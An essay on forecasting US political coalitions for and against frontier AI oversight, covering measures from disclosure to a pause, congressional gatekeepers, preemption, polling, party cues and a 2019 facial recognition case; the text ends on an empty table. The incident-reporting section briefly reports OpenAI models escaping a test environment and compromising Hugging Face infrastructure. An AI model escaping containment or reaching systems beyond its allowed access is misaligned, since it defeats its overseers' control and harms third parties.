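# Forecasting the Political Coalitions Around Frontier AI Oversight

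## What a coalition forecast has to predict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, legislators and regulators, especially in the United States and the European Union, have argued over how far government or outside experts should be able to check or restrain these companies. An oversight measure is a rule that gives government or outside experts that ability. A coalition is the set of politicians and organised groups that act together for or against a particular measure, whatever their reasons.

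Members of a coalition can have very different reasons for joining it. A coalition for a reporting rule might include a senator who fears engineered pandemics, another who distrusts large technology companies, and a developer that would rather face one federal rule than fifty state ones. They may agree on nothing but the text of the rule, so a change to the text can split them. Forecasting a coalition means estimating who will take which side on each measure, and whether there will be enough of them to pass or block a law.

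### From published plans to a pause

The mildest measure in common use requires a developer to publish a safety framework, a document that says which dangers the developer tests for and what it does about them. California has required this since Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*). Supporters like the measure because it lets outsiders hold a company to its own words at little cost. Critics object that the company writes the standard it will be judged by. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists safety frameworks, their publication and risk assessments among the measures that recur in American and foreign rules.

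Incident reporting rules oblige developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The case for reporting is that regulators learn of a failure before someone repeats it. Companies worry about handing rivals, attackers or plaintiffs a record of their faults, and the definition of an incident also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European regulator, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

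People who doubt an AI company's account of its own safety have an obvious reason to want outside audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that Illinois became the first US state to require them when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The practical objection is that few qualified auditors exist, and a company that picks its own may pick a lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this.

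An agency with the power to order corrections could require a developer to fix a specific fault, much as a car-safety regulator can order a recall. Supporters argue that an audit that finds problems changes little if it has no consequences, while opponents doubt that officials would know which fix works.

A blocking power lets government stop a model's release altogether. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and in the same passage warned against heavy-handed regulation. Blocking is attractive because it acts before the harm, but it also gives officials power over a company's whole business, which they could use slowly, badly or for political ends. Some proposals stop just short of it. One framework would have required CAISI, the federal government's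 AI testing centre, to test models before release, but CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have gone ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) judges that a pre-release check of this kind works only as well as the agency is staffed.

A pause would stop the whole industry from developing more advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has called for one, arguing that the danger is an emergency. Opponents respond that China would keep developing such models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would accept a verifiable pause only if it were global and included China, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

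Support for AI oversight does not necessarily fall steadily as the measures get stricter. A politician who wants a pause may reject a disclosure law as a token gesture, and a company may welcome audits in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. When Amodei promised to push for AI legislation, the outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them, attacking both the industry and the regulation it backs. Asking whether someone "supports AI regulation" is therefore useful only if the question names the measure.

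### How a bill becomes law, and who can stop it

A bill in the US Congress has to pass several gatekeepers, people or bodies able to stop it before a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and its chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber.

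A bill that survives committee still needs a place on the floor schedule, which the majority party's leaders largely control in the House of Representatives. They can use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which requires two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill. They can also go through the Rules Committee, which the majority controls, and then pass the bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster a bill by keeping debate open indefinitely. Ending debate, called cloture, normally takes 60 of the 100 senators.

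Both chambers must then agree to identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so legislators usually have to accommodate the president well before the bill reaches him.

Sponsors can avoid part of this route by attaching a measure to a larger bill that leaders already intend to pass. House Republicans did this in May 2025, when they put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. Bills also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so any AI bill that the outgoing Congress fails to enact by early January 2027 must start again.

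### The position from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, while the Republican president, Donald Trump, stays in office. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026) described the result as a new era of divided government. The Democratic caucus will have 56 senators, including two independents. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the party had at least 259 of 435 House seats on 2 December, with three contests undecided. Democrats will therefore choose the Speaker of the House and chair every committee.

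Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, works out how many Republican votes Democrats still need. The table does the same calculation for the other stages, assuming that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Stage | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage, ordinary rule | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| House passage, suspension of the rules | 290 | 259 | 31 |
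| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage after cloture | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Veto override, House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Veto override, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three undecided seats, the 31 would fall to 28. Going from four Republican senators to eleven may also be easier than it looks. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies legislative gridlock, told Stevenson that a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might move far enough to attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are near the ideological centre. Others interviewed for the same article were more pessimistic about bipartisan lawmaking. An override would also have to pass the House.

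The 60-vote rule could change. Chuck Schumer kept his post as Senate Democratic leader on 1 December and has not committed himself on the filibuster since the election. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, expects no showdown over the rule before Trump loses the veto in January 2029. A smaller proposal from one Democrat and one Republican would let bipartisan bills pass the Senate by simple majority, but adopting it would take 67 votes. Reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, already avoids the filibuster, but the president can still veto those bills.

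Some congressional powers can be used without any Republican support. Committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas, and a Senate majority can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress would therefore face far fewer obstacles to investigating an AI company in 2027 than to regulating one.

### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, and it divides people who agree about nearly everything else. Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report serious incidents within three days, and Congress later sets a limit of fifteen. If the federal law is a floor, states may be stricter than Congress but not more lenient, so the three-day rule stands and a neighbouring state's thirty-day rule no longer applies. If the federal law is a ceiling, no state may require more than Congress does, so the three-day rule no longer applies.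 Congress might also try to bar state rules without replacing them, in which case developers would have no deadline anywhere.

The choice can depend on one sentence of a statute, a savings clause that preserves stricter state laws (Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, 2022). The federal Clean Water Act sets this kind of floor, and states have adopted tougher water quality standards above it.

For a forecaster, that sentence can matter more than the reporting duty. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, wants a strong federal floor that leaves state authority intact. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, cites that demand but notes that votes from both parties are still needed. Anthropic would accept preemption if the federal regime were at least as strict as the state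 laws it displaced. All three could endorse the same fifteen-day limit and still disagree about whether to support the bill that contains it.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews earlier technologies and concludes that Congress seldom preempts state law without supplying a federal rule, and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. Disputes over preemption tend to end in a deal when industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal one. In the 1960s, carmakers opposed California's limits on exhaust emissions, then asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules and allowed only California to seek a waiver.

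In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the feared conflict between state AI laws had not yet arrived. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers. But a March 2026 amendment brought New York's law close to California's, so the number of laws overstates how much they conflict.

### Five things a forecast can be about

Public opinion, politicians' statements, sponsorship, recorded votes and enacted law are easy to confuse, but one can change without the others. Opinion is the broadest of them. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published document to a ban, so a forecaster could have predicted that figure exactly without knowing how likely any particular measure was to pass.

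Statements are more specific, and they are easy to make. Trump's call for a single federal standard was an accurate guide to his later requests but a poor guide to the actions of Congress, which had not enacted such a standard a year later.

Sponsoring a bill commits a politician a little more, because it puts their name to a specific text. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would set national rules on audits and incident reporting, had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, and five original cosponsors from both parties. These six names show who is willing to work together, but reveal much less about the other 429 members of the House. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of AI bills introduced in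 the two chambers by September. State legislatures give a sense of how many such bills usually fail, since only 150 of the nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced there became law, about one in eight.

Recorded votes are imperfect evidence of legislators' positions, partly because gatekeepers decide which votes take place. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so recorded votes are a selected sample. Legislators' votes can also differ from their preferences. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the tax and spending bill, but not all 99 were settled opponents of preemption. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had backed the ban, voted with the majority and said two months later that the idea would return.

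Whether a bill becomes law depends on the governor as well as the legislature. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill more demanding than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it. A forecaster who correctly predicted the vote could still have been wrong about whether the bill would become law. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, which would have surprised anyone who took his veto as a refusal to regulate frontier developers at all. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only with changes, so even a forecaster who correctly predicted that it would become law could have been wrong about what it required.

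Part of the gap between early success and final law arises because the risk of failure accumulates over successive stages. Suppose a bill must pass five stages and has a 60 per cent chance of passing each one it reaches. Its chance of becoming law is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law when it starts out, even though it is more likely than not to pass any stage it reaches.

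### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast names a measure, a date, an outcome and a probability. "Momentum for AI safety will build in Congress" cannot be checked, because it does not specify what would count against it. A hypothetical example of a checkable forecast is a 15 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2027, the Senate votes for cloture on a bill that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents to a federal agency. The Senate's published roll calls would show whether this happened. One outcome cannot show whether 15 per cent was a good estimate, but stating probabilities allows a long run of forecasts to be scored, for instance with the Brier score.

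A forecast of the coalition as well as the result needs a count of members, such as "at least ten senators from each party." Without one, observers could disagree about whether the coalition was bipartisan. Four Republicans, for example, would be enough to break a filibuster in 2027, but they are fewer than a tenth of the party's 44 senators.

The forecaster also has to word the question precisely, deciding beforehand whether a reporting rule in the annual defence bill would count and whether a voluntary scheme would. The wording has to allow for changes in official terms too. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone who resolved the question by searching official documents for the old term could miss the rule it asked about.

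## How parties and voters take sides on a new technology

Few politicians have a position on a technology when it is new. Positions develop over several years, and usually neither party owns the issue at the start. A party owns an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to handle that issue, as many Americans have long trusted Republicans on crime and Democrats on health care. In the 2010s, neither party owned AI or had much of a record on it, and members of both joined the House AI caucus, founded in 2017, and the Senate AI caucus, founded in 2019.

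Politicians and interest groups then compete to define the problem. They can describe software that ranks job applicants as a threat to privacy, a source of racial discrimination, a way for small firms to save money, or an American product that has to beat a Chinese one. Each definition suggests a different remedy, and some revive old disputes between the parties.

A widely accepted definition of a new technology tends to place it within an existing policy subsystem, meaning the committees, agencies, interest groups and experts that usually handle one policy area. If hiring software becomes a civil rights question, the bill goes to people who have argued about civil rights for decades, and their existing allies and opponents join the debate.

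Party leaders may then take sides in public. This signal, called a party cue, shows voters and ordinary legislators which side their party is on and saves them the work of studying a technical bill. Voters who trust the leader may adopt the same position, and those who dislike the leader may adopt the opposite one.

Voters do not always wait for a cue from leaders, however. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and four colleagues. They sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs about AI's economic effects and found that these beliefs already lined up with political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies that delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and help for workers who change industries. Some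 voters may therefore take sides by applying values they already hold. This matters to a forecaster because these voters are harder to move than those who follow leaders and can change sides as soon as the leaders do.

### Three theories of when coalitions hold

Political scientists disagree about how long the resulting coalitions last. In the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier began to develop in the 1980s, people in a policy subsystem group around shared beliefs, some of which they give up far more readily than others. Someone who thinks government should restrain powerful companies might accept a reporting deadline of fifteen days instead of three, but would rarely abandon that belief. Coalitions in an established subsystem should therefore last a decade or more, until a disaster or a change of government upsets the balance between them or evidence slowly changes minds.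 In a new subsystem, where few people have settled beliefs, coalitions should be loose and unstable.

Sabatier's idea of a coalition is too narrow for forecasting votes. It does not cover a developer and a safety group that back the same rule for different reasons, and his framework gives no reason to expect their alliance to continue after the fight over the bill ends.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a policy can stay stable for a long time while a small circle of officials and interest groups runs it and the public sees it in only one way. Short bursts of rapid change interrupt these stable periods, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s, a sympathetic congressional committee and a single agency oversaw the industry, and people associated nuclear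 power with progress. Critics later drew public attention to accidents and waste, took their case to the courts, the states and other committees, and ended the industry's protected position. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, a long period of stability is poor evidence that a coalition will last.

Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) gives the parties the main role in its account of how race came to divide American politics. In the 1950s the two parties in Congress did not differ clearly on civil rights, and voters saw little difference between them. Over the following decade Democratic politicians moved towards supporting civil rights and Republican politicians moved away, and the 1964 presidential election made the difference clear. Voters then sorted themselves between the parties over many years. Carmines and Stimson thought few issues go this far, but an issue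 that does can divide the parties long after the politicians who began the split have left.

The three theories differ on what would happen if a new president from the other party reversed the government's line on AI. Sabatier's framework implies that committed legislators, companies and safety groups would mostly keep their positions, while their access to power would change. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the outcome to depend largely on whether the handover also moved the issue to different committees and agencies, or changed how the public sees it. Carmines and Stimson would expect the president's party in Congress to adopt the new position first and its voters to follow later. None of the three theories predicts much stability while an issue is still new.

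### Five state bills from before ChatGPT

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied this early stage for AI in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They combined a survey of legislators with the history of particular bills. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, but only 129 offices, in 44 states, took part, a response rate of about 2 per cent.

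Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of all state legislators. Only about 43 Democrats answered, so chance alone could make any figure for Democrats wrong by about 15 points in either direction. Offices that answer a survey about AI may also care more about the subject than those that don't.

About 96 per cent of respondents wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65 per cent preferred to start regulating it at once, with no significant difference by party on these general questions. Party differences were larger on questions about formal regulation, policing or weapons.

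| Legislators who said that... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| they would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| government needs to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
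| risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

In a sample this small, the gaps of around 30 points deserve far more weight than those of 6 or 9. Jacobson and her colleagues found another large gap on expanding government's own capacity and expertise in AI, which Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support. They found no significant party difference on compulsory risk assessments for certain AI products, which 45 per cent of respondents favoured. For frontier AI, this suggests that a duty on companies may divide the parties less than a measure that needs a large new agency, such as a power to block models.

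The researchers also looked for the dimensions that best explained the answers of the 91 legislators who completed twelve key questions. The main dimension, which accounted for 54 per cent of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation. Party played little part in it, so a legislator's party was at that point a poor guide to how worried they were about AI. Party mattered more on a weaker dimension that accounted for 21 per cent.

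Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, so the bills are a better test. The researchers chose four cases, covering five bills, from the few state laws that actually regulated AI.

In Idaho in 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could carry racial bias, and opponents replied that the bias was speculative or did not exist. Chaney and his allies then shifted to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. They dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the public's right to inspect them, and won unanimous support in a Republican-dominated legislature. The bill's most active backer was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, whose business shrinks when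 courts release defendants without bail. An industry threatened by a new technology can therefore bring Republicans into a coalition for regulation.

A stronger policy tool can weaken agreement between parties, as it did in Illinois. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later the legislature considered an amendment requiring employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they let AI alone decide who got an in-person interview. The amendment contained no penalties, and one Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as a minimal burden, but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

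Some Republican legislators in Colorado opposed one bill on algorithms and voted for a stricter one a year later. The first, passed in 2021, prohibited discrimination by insurers' algorithms, and every Republican opposed it. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the bill or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. The second bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported the pause, and only two witnesses testified against it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

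Jacobson and her colleagues trace these differences to four possible partisan triggers: the definition of the problem, the policy tool, the participants in the debate, and the policy subsystem the bill falls under. Sponsors can try to avoid a trigger by placing an issue in whichever policy area has the friendliest politics, which the researchers call subsystem shopping. Colorado's sponsors, for example, combined schools with policing, so the debate was not only about crime. Venue shopping, a better-known idea, means choosing an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

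The triggers are more useful for explaining a vote than for predicting one. Colorado's two bills differed in topic, witnesses and opponents, so comparing them cannot show which difference won over the Republicans. Academics may soften party conflict, or they may be more prominent at hearings where no large industry is fighting the bill. All five bills also became law, so the sample excludes any bill that party conflict killed. The researchers acknowledge this last limit, and they suspect that some of the agreement was shallow. For example, a Republican might back a notification rule to prevent stricter regulation, while a Democrat backs it as a first step towards stricter regulation.

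### Parties in office and in opposition

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and made AI much harder for politicians to ignore. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more strongly and consistently, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys.

So party conflict did not simply grow as AI became more prominent. The Republican officials' move could reflect alarm at what the new systems could do. It also happened under a Democratic president, Joe Biden, and an opposition party may find it easier to worry about a technology that someone else is responsible for.

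Evidence from other countries makes the second explanation more plausible. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used language models to find the speeches about AI and work, and to label how each speaker described AI and what they proposed to do about it. Governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and to favour promoting it, while opposition parties tended to present it as a threat and to favour regulation. The pattern held after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year.

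Parties' positions still varied with ideology. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly wanted to promote AI, while the radical left most clearly favoured restricting it. Social democrats saw AI about equally as a threat and an opportunity, but their proposals leaned towards adoption. Across all parties, 55.2 per cent of the responses that speakers proposed were for adoption and investment, and 21.8 per cent were for regulation and restriction.

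These speeches are about AI and jobs, and they made up less than 1 per cent of the total even in 2026. A party that welcomes AI in the workplace could still want strict tests for dangerous models. The finding is also hard to apply to divided government, because a party that controls the legislature but not the presidency is partly in office and partly in opposition.

### Voters after the presidency changed hands

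American voters saw a clearer change in January 2025, when Donald Trump replaced Biden as president. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) compares a survey from 2024 with one of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The table shows the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, with little or no confidence in government and in companies.

| Little or no confidence in... | Party | 2024 | February 2026 |
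|---|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more sceptical of government than Democrats. By 2026 Democrats were 13 points more sceptical than Republicans, a swing of 29 points in under two years. Scepticism among the whole public rose by only 5 points, from 62 to 67 per cent, so the total alone does not show most of the change.

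Opinion of some technology companies also became more partisan. In the annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, after a public fight in which the company refused to let the Trump administration use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that some people judge an AI company by its relationship with the president, although the two companies differ in many other ways.

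### Trust in the president, or a view of AI?

The swing in Pew's figures may instead reflect opinions of whoever runs the government. Pew asked whether people were confident that "the US government" can regulate AI. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials and distrusts Trump's could give opposite answers in 2024 and 2026 without changing any of their views about AI.

Two earlier Pew surveys support this reading. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had evidently not lost faith in AI regulation itself, since 54 per cent of them trusted the European Union to do it, compared with a third of Republicans. In June 2025, similar shares of both parties,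 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

Trust in the incumbent does not explain everything, though. The parties also moved apart by 13 points on Pew's question about companies, which does not mention the government. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found in daily polling that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the November 2024 election. Biden was still president, so respondents could not have been judging Trump's record on AI. They may have been reacting to his victory, or to Elon Musk's prominence in the campaign. Democrats' concern about AI had also risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, under a president of their own party, so some of their unease has nothing to do with who governs.

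Most likely, Pew's question about government mainly measures trust in the incumbent, and a smaller but real division over the industry has also emerged. Pollsters could check this by asking the same question about state governments. If Democrats in California trust their own state to regulate AI but distrust Washington, their answers mostly depend on who is in charge. Until they do, a forecaster should not count the 74 per cent of Democrats who lack confidence in federal regulation as opponents of it, because many of them want more regulation.

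The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. In the survey, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8 per cent of all respondents said it had done too much.

The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Among Democrats 73 per cent said yes, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Most of the gap on AI regulation therefore reflects ordinary party loyalty rather than deep division over AI. Many voters had yet to see a difference between the parties on the issue. It drew the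 most answers of "about the same", from 22 per cent of each party, compared with 6 or 7 per cent on immigration.

Polls about particular safeguards tend to find small party gaps. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans said the industry needs guardrails. The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for AI safety measures, and "guardrails" is vague, so the small gap between the parties is more informative than the size of the majorities.

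Republican leaders have not given their voters a consistent cue. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes a split between Trump, whose agenda is largely deregulatory, and some Republicans in the states. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempts to preempt state AI laws, and the administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

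Trump's position has also changed. In *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco presents a poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. The poll found strong support for national security testing and independent audits while the White House was considering an executive order on oversight. Rocco notes that these voters agree with Trump's recent statements, but a single poll cannot show whether the voters were following Trump or he was following them.

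### Experiments on cues and arguments

An experiment could separate leaders' influence from voters' own views. Researchers would show everyone the same AI bill and tell a randomly chosen half that Trump supports it. Because chance decides who is told, any difference in support between the two halves beyond sampling error would be the effect of his endorsement. Repeating the experiment with a Democratic leader would show whether people also turn against a bill when the other party's leader supports it.

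Experiments testing how party cues affect opinion on AI regulation are hard to find, though they are common on other subjects. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, ran two survey experiments that randomly varied the parties' stances on an imaginary free trade agreement, and found that negative cues reduced support for it. Like AI, trade is technical and divides both parties internally, but Americans have heard politicians argue about it for generations. A cue on AI could have a larger effect because people know less about it, or a smaller one because they do not yet see the issue in party terms.

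*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), the closest experiment on AI, tested whether people excuse their own side. Some respondents read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. Reading about the deception raised support for stricter AI regulation, including a halt to development, but did not significantly lower respondents' opinion of the party responsible. Because the experiment was about scandals, it does not show how voters would react if a leader endorsed a bill.

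Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political arguments without party labels in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or none. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

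The statements also drew people's views of AI closer together. The pessimistic one had more effect on people who began with a favourable view of AI, and the optimistic one on people who began with an unfavourable view. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made participants about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest these results help explain why parties had said so little about AI, because campaigning on it may neither divide voters usefully nor move them to act. However, the statements came from a fictitious politician with no party. If they came from Trump or a leading Democrat, voters might react differently, and the statements could increase polarisation.

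In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) also hid the speakers' names. They showed real quotations to almost 6,200 Americans in a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Sixty per cent agreed with a passage from Pope Leo XIV asking AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 per cent agreed with one from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, describing AI as a force against the working man. Agreement was 38 per cent for a passage from Sam Altman of OpenAI on his hopes for scientific progress and 35 per cent for a call to cut red tape from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. The lowest agreement, 32 per cent, was for a passage from the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI's development a moral obligation.

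The ranking shows which of these arguments appealed to voters who did not know their sources. It depends heavily on the passages the institute picked, since almost anyone can agree with a plea for moral discernment. If a second group had seen the names, the difference between the groups would have measured the effect of Hawley's or Sacks's name as a cue.

Toscano and Stone did use party labels in a separate experiment on candidates. They told each respondent about one stance taken by either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, and asked whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for that person. Candidates of both parties gained by promising to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Support for limiting state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, including among Republican-leaning voters, but did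 not hurt them elsewhere. Toscano and Stone concede that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Still, Trump had been demanding a single federal standard for two months when the results came out, and Republican-leaning voters in his strongest states had not adopted his position. They may have disagreed with it or never heard of it.

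## Facial recognition: agreement in 2019, reversals by 2022

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of named faces. By 2019 many American police forces used it, no federal law governed it, and neither party had settled on a position. That year, progressive Democrats and conservative Republicans called for limits at the same congressional hearing, and the committee's chairman predicted a bill. We can now judge that prediction against seven years of bills, bans and repeals.

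### The hearings of May and June 2019

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform met on 22 May 2019, when Democrats controlled the House and Trump was in his first term. Its transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), shows members reaching a similar conclusion from very different fears. The chairman, Elijah Cummings, was a Democrat from Baltimore, where police had used facial recognition in 2015 to find people at protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who was fatally injured in custody. Cummings had marched in those protests and thought police had probably scanned his face.

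Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, was more worried about federal agencies. He objected that the FBI could search driving-licence photographs from about 18 states although no elected official had approved it. He also accused the tax authority of targeting people for their political beliefs, and brought up Peter Strzok, an FBI agent who had sent text messages hostile to Trump. Jordan wanted a "time out". Mark Meadows, a Republican from North Carolina, credited Cummings with finding "the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together" and offered to work on legislation.

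Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York, spent much of her time on companies. She asked about firms that collect people's facial data without consent and submitted an article about Amazon's meetings with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). She too welcomed the agreement between the parties.

Cummings said that he had spoken to Jordan and that "we're going to get a bill out," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan thumbs-down to facial recognition technology*. He gave no date, and "out" could have meant introduced, approved by the committee or passed into law. He wanted a moratorium while the industry fixed a defective product.

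The same hearing gave reasons to doubt him. Three of the five witnesses wanted a moratorium on police use. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, wanted to ban scanning crowds but let police search for a suspect if they met a stricter standard than an ordinary warrant requires. Cedric Alexander, a former police chief, doubted that a complete halt was the answer. Harley Rouda, a Democrat, preferred rules for proper use because he thought bad actors would ignore a ban. Cummings himself called the moratorium an open question.

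By the second hearing, on 4 June, the area of agreement looked smaller. IAPP's *At House hearing, lawmakers want answers on facial recognition from TSA, FBI* reports that Jordan still saw "a lot of common ground". But the summary by House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition* (2019), claimed strong bipartisan support only for more transparency, a much weaker remedy than a moratorium. Ocasio-Cortez had already warned, according to StateScoop's *‘Bipartisan consensus’ in place for facial recognition regulation, lawmakers say*, that the opposition was bipartisan too, because technology companies had influence in both parties.

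### What Congress did next

Members of Congress introduced bills, but almost all the sponsors were Democrats. The table lists the main proposals on government use, and its last column gives the number of sponsors named in bill records, press releases and news reports.

| Introduced | Bill | Main effect | Sponsors named |
|---|---|---|---|
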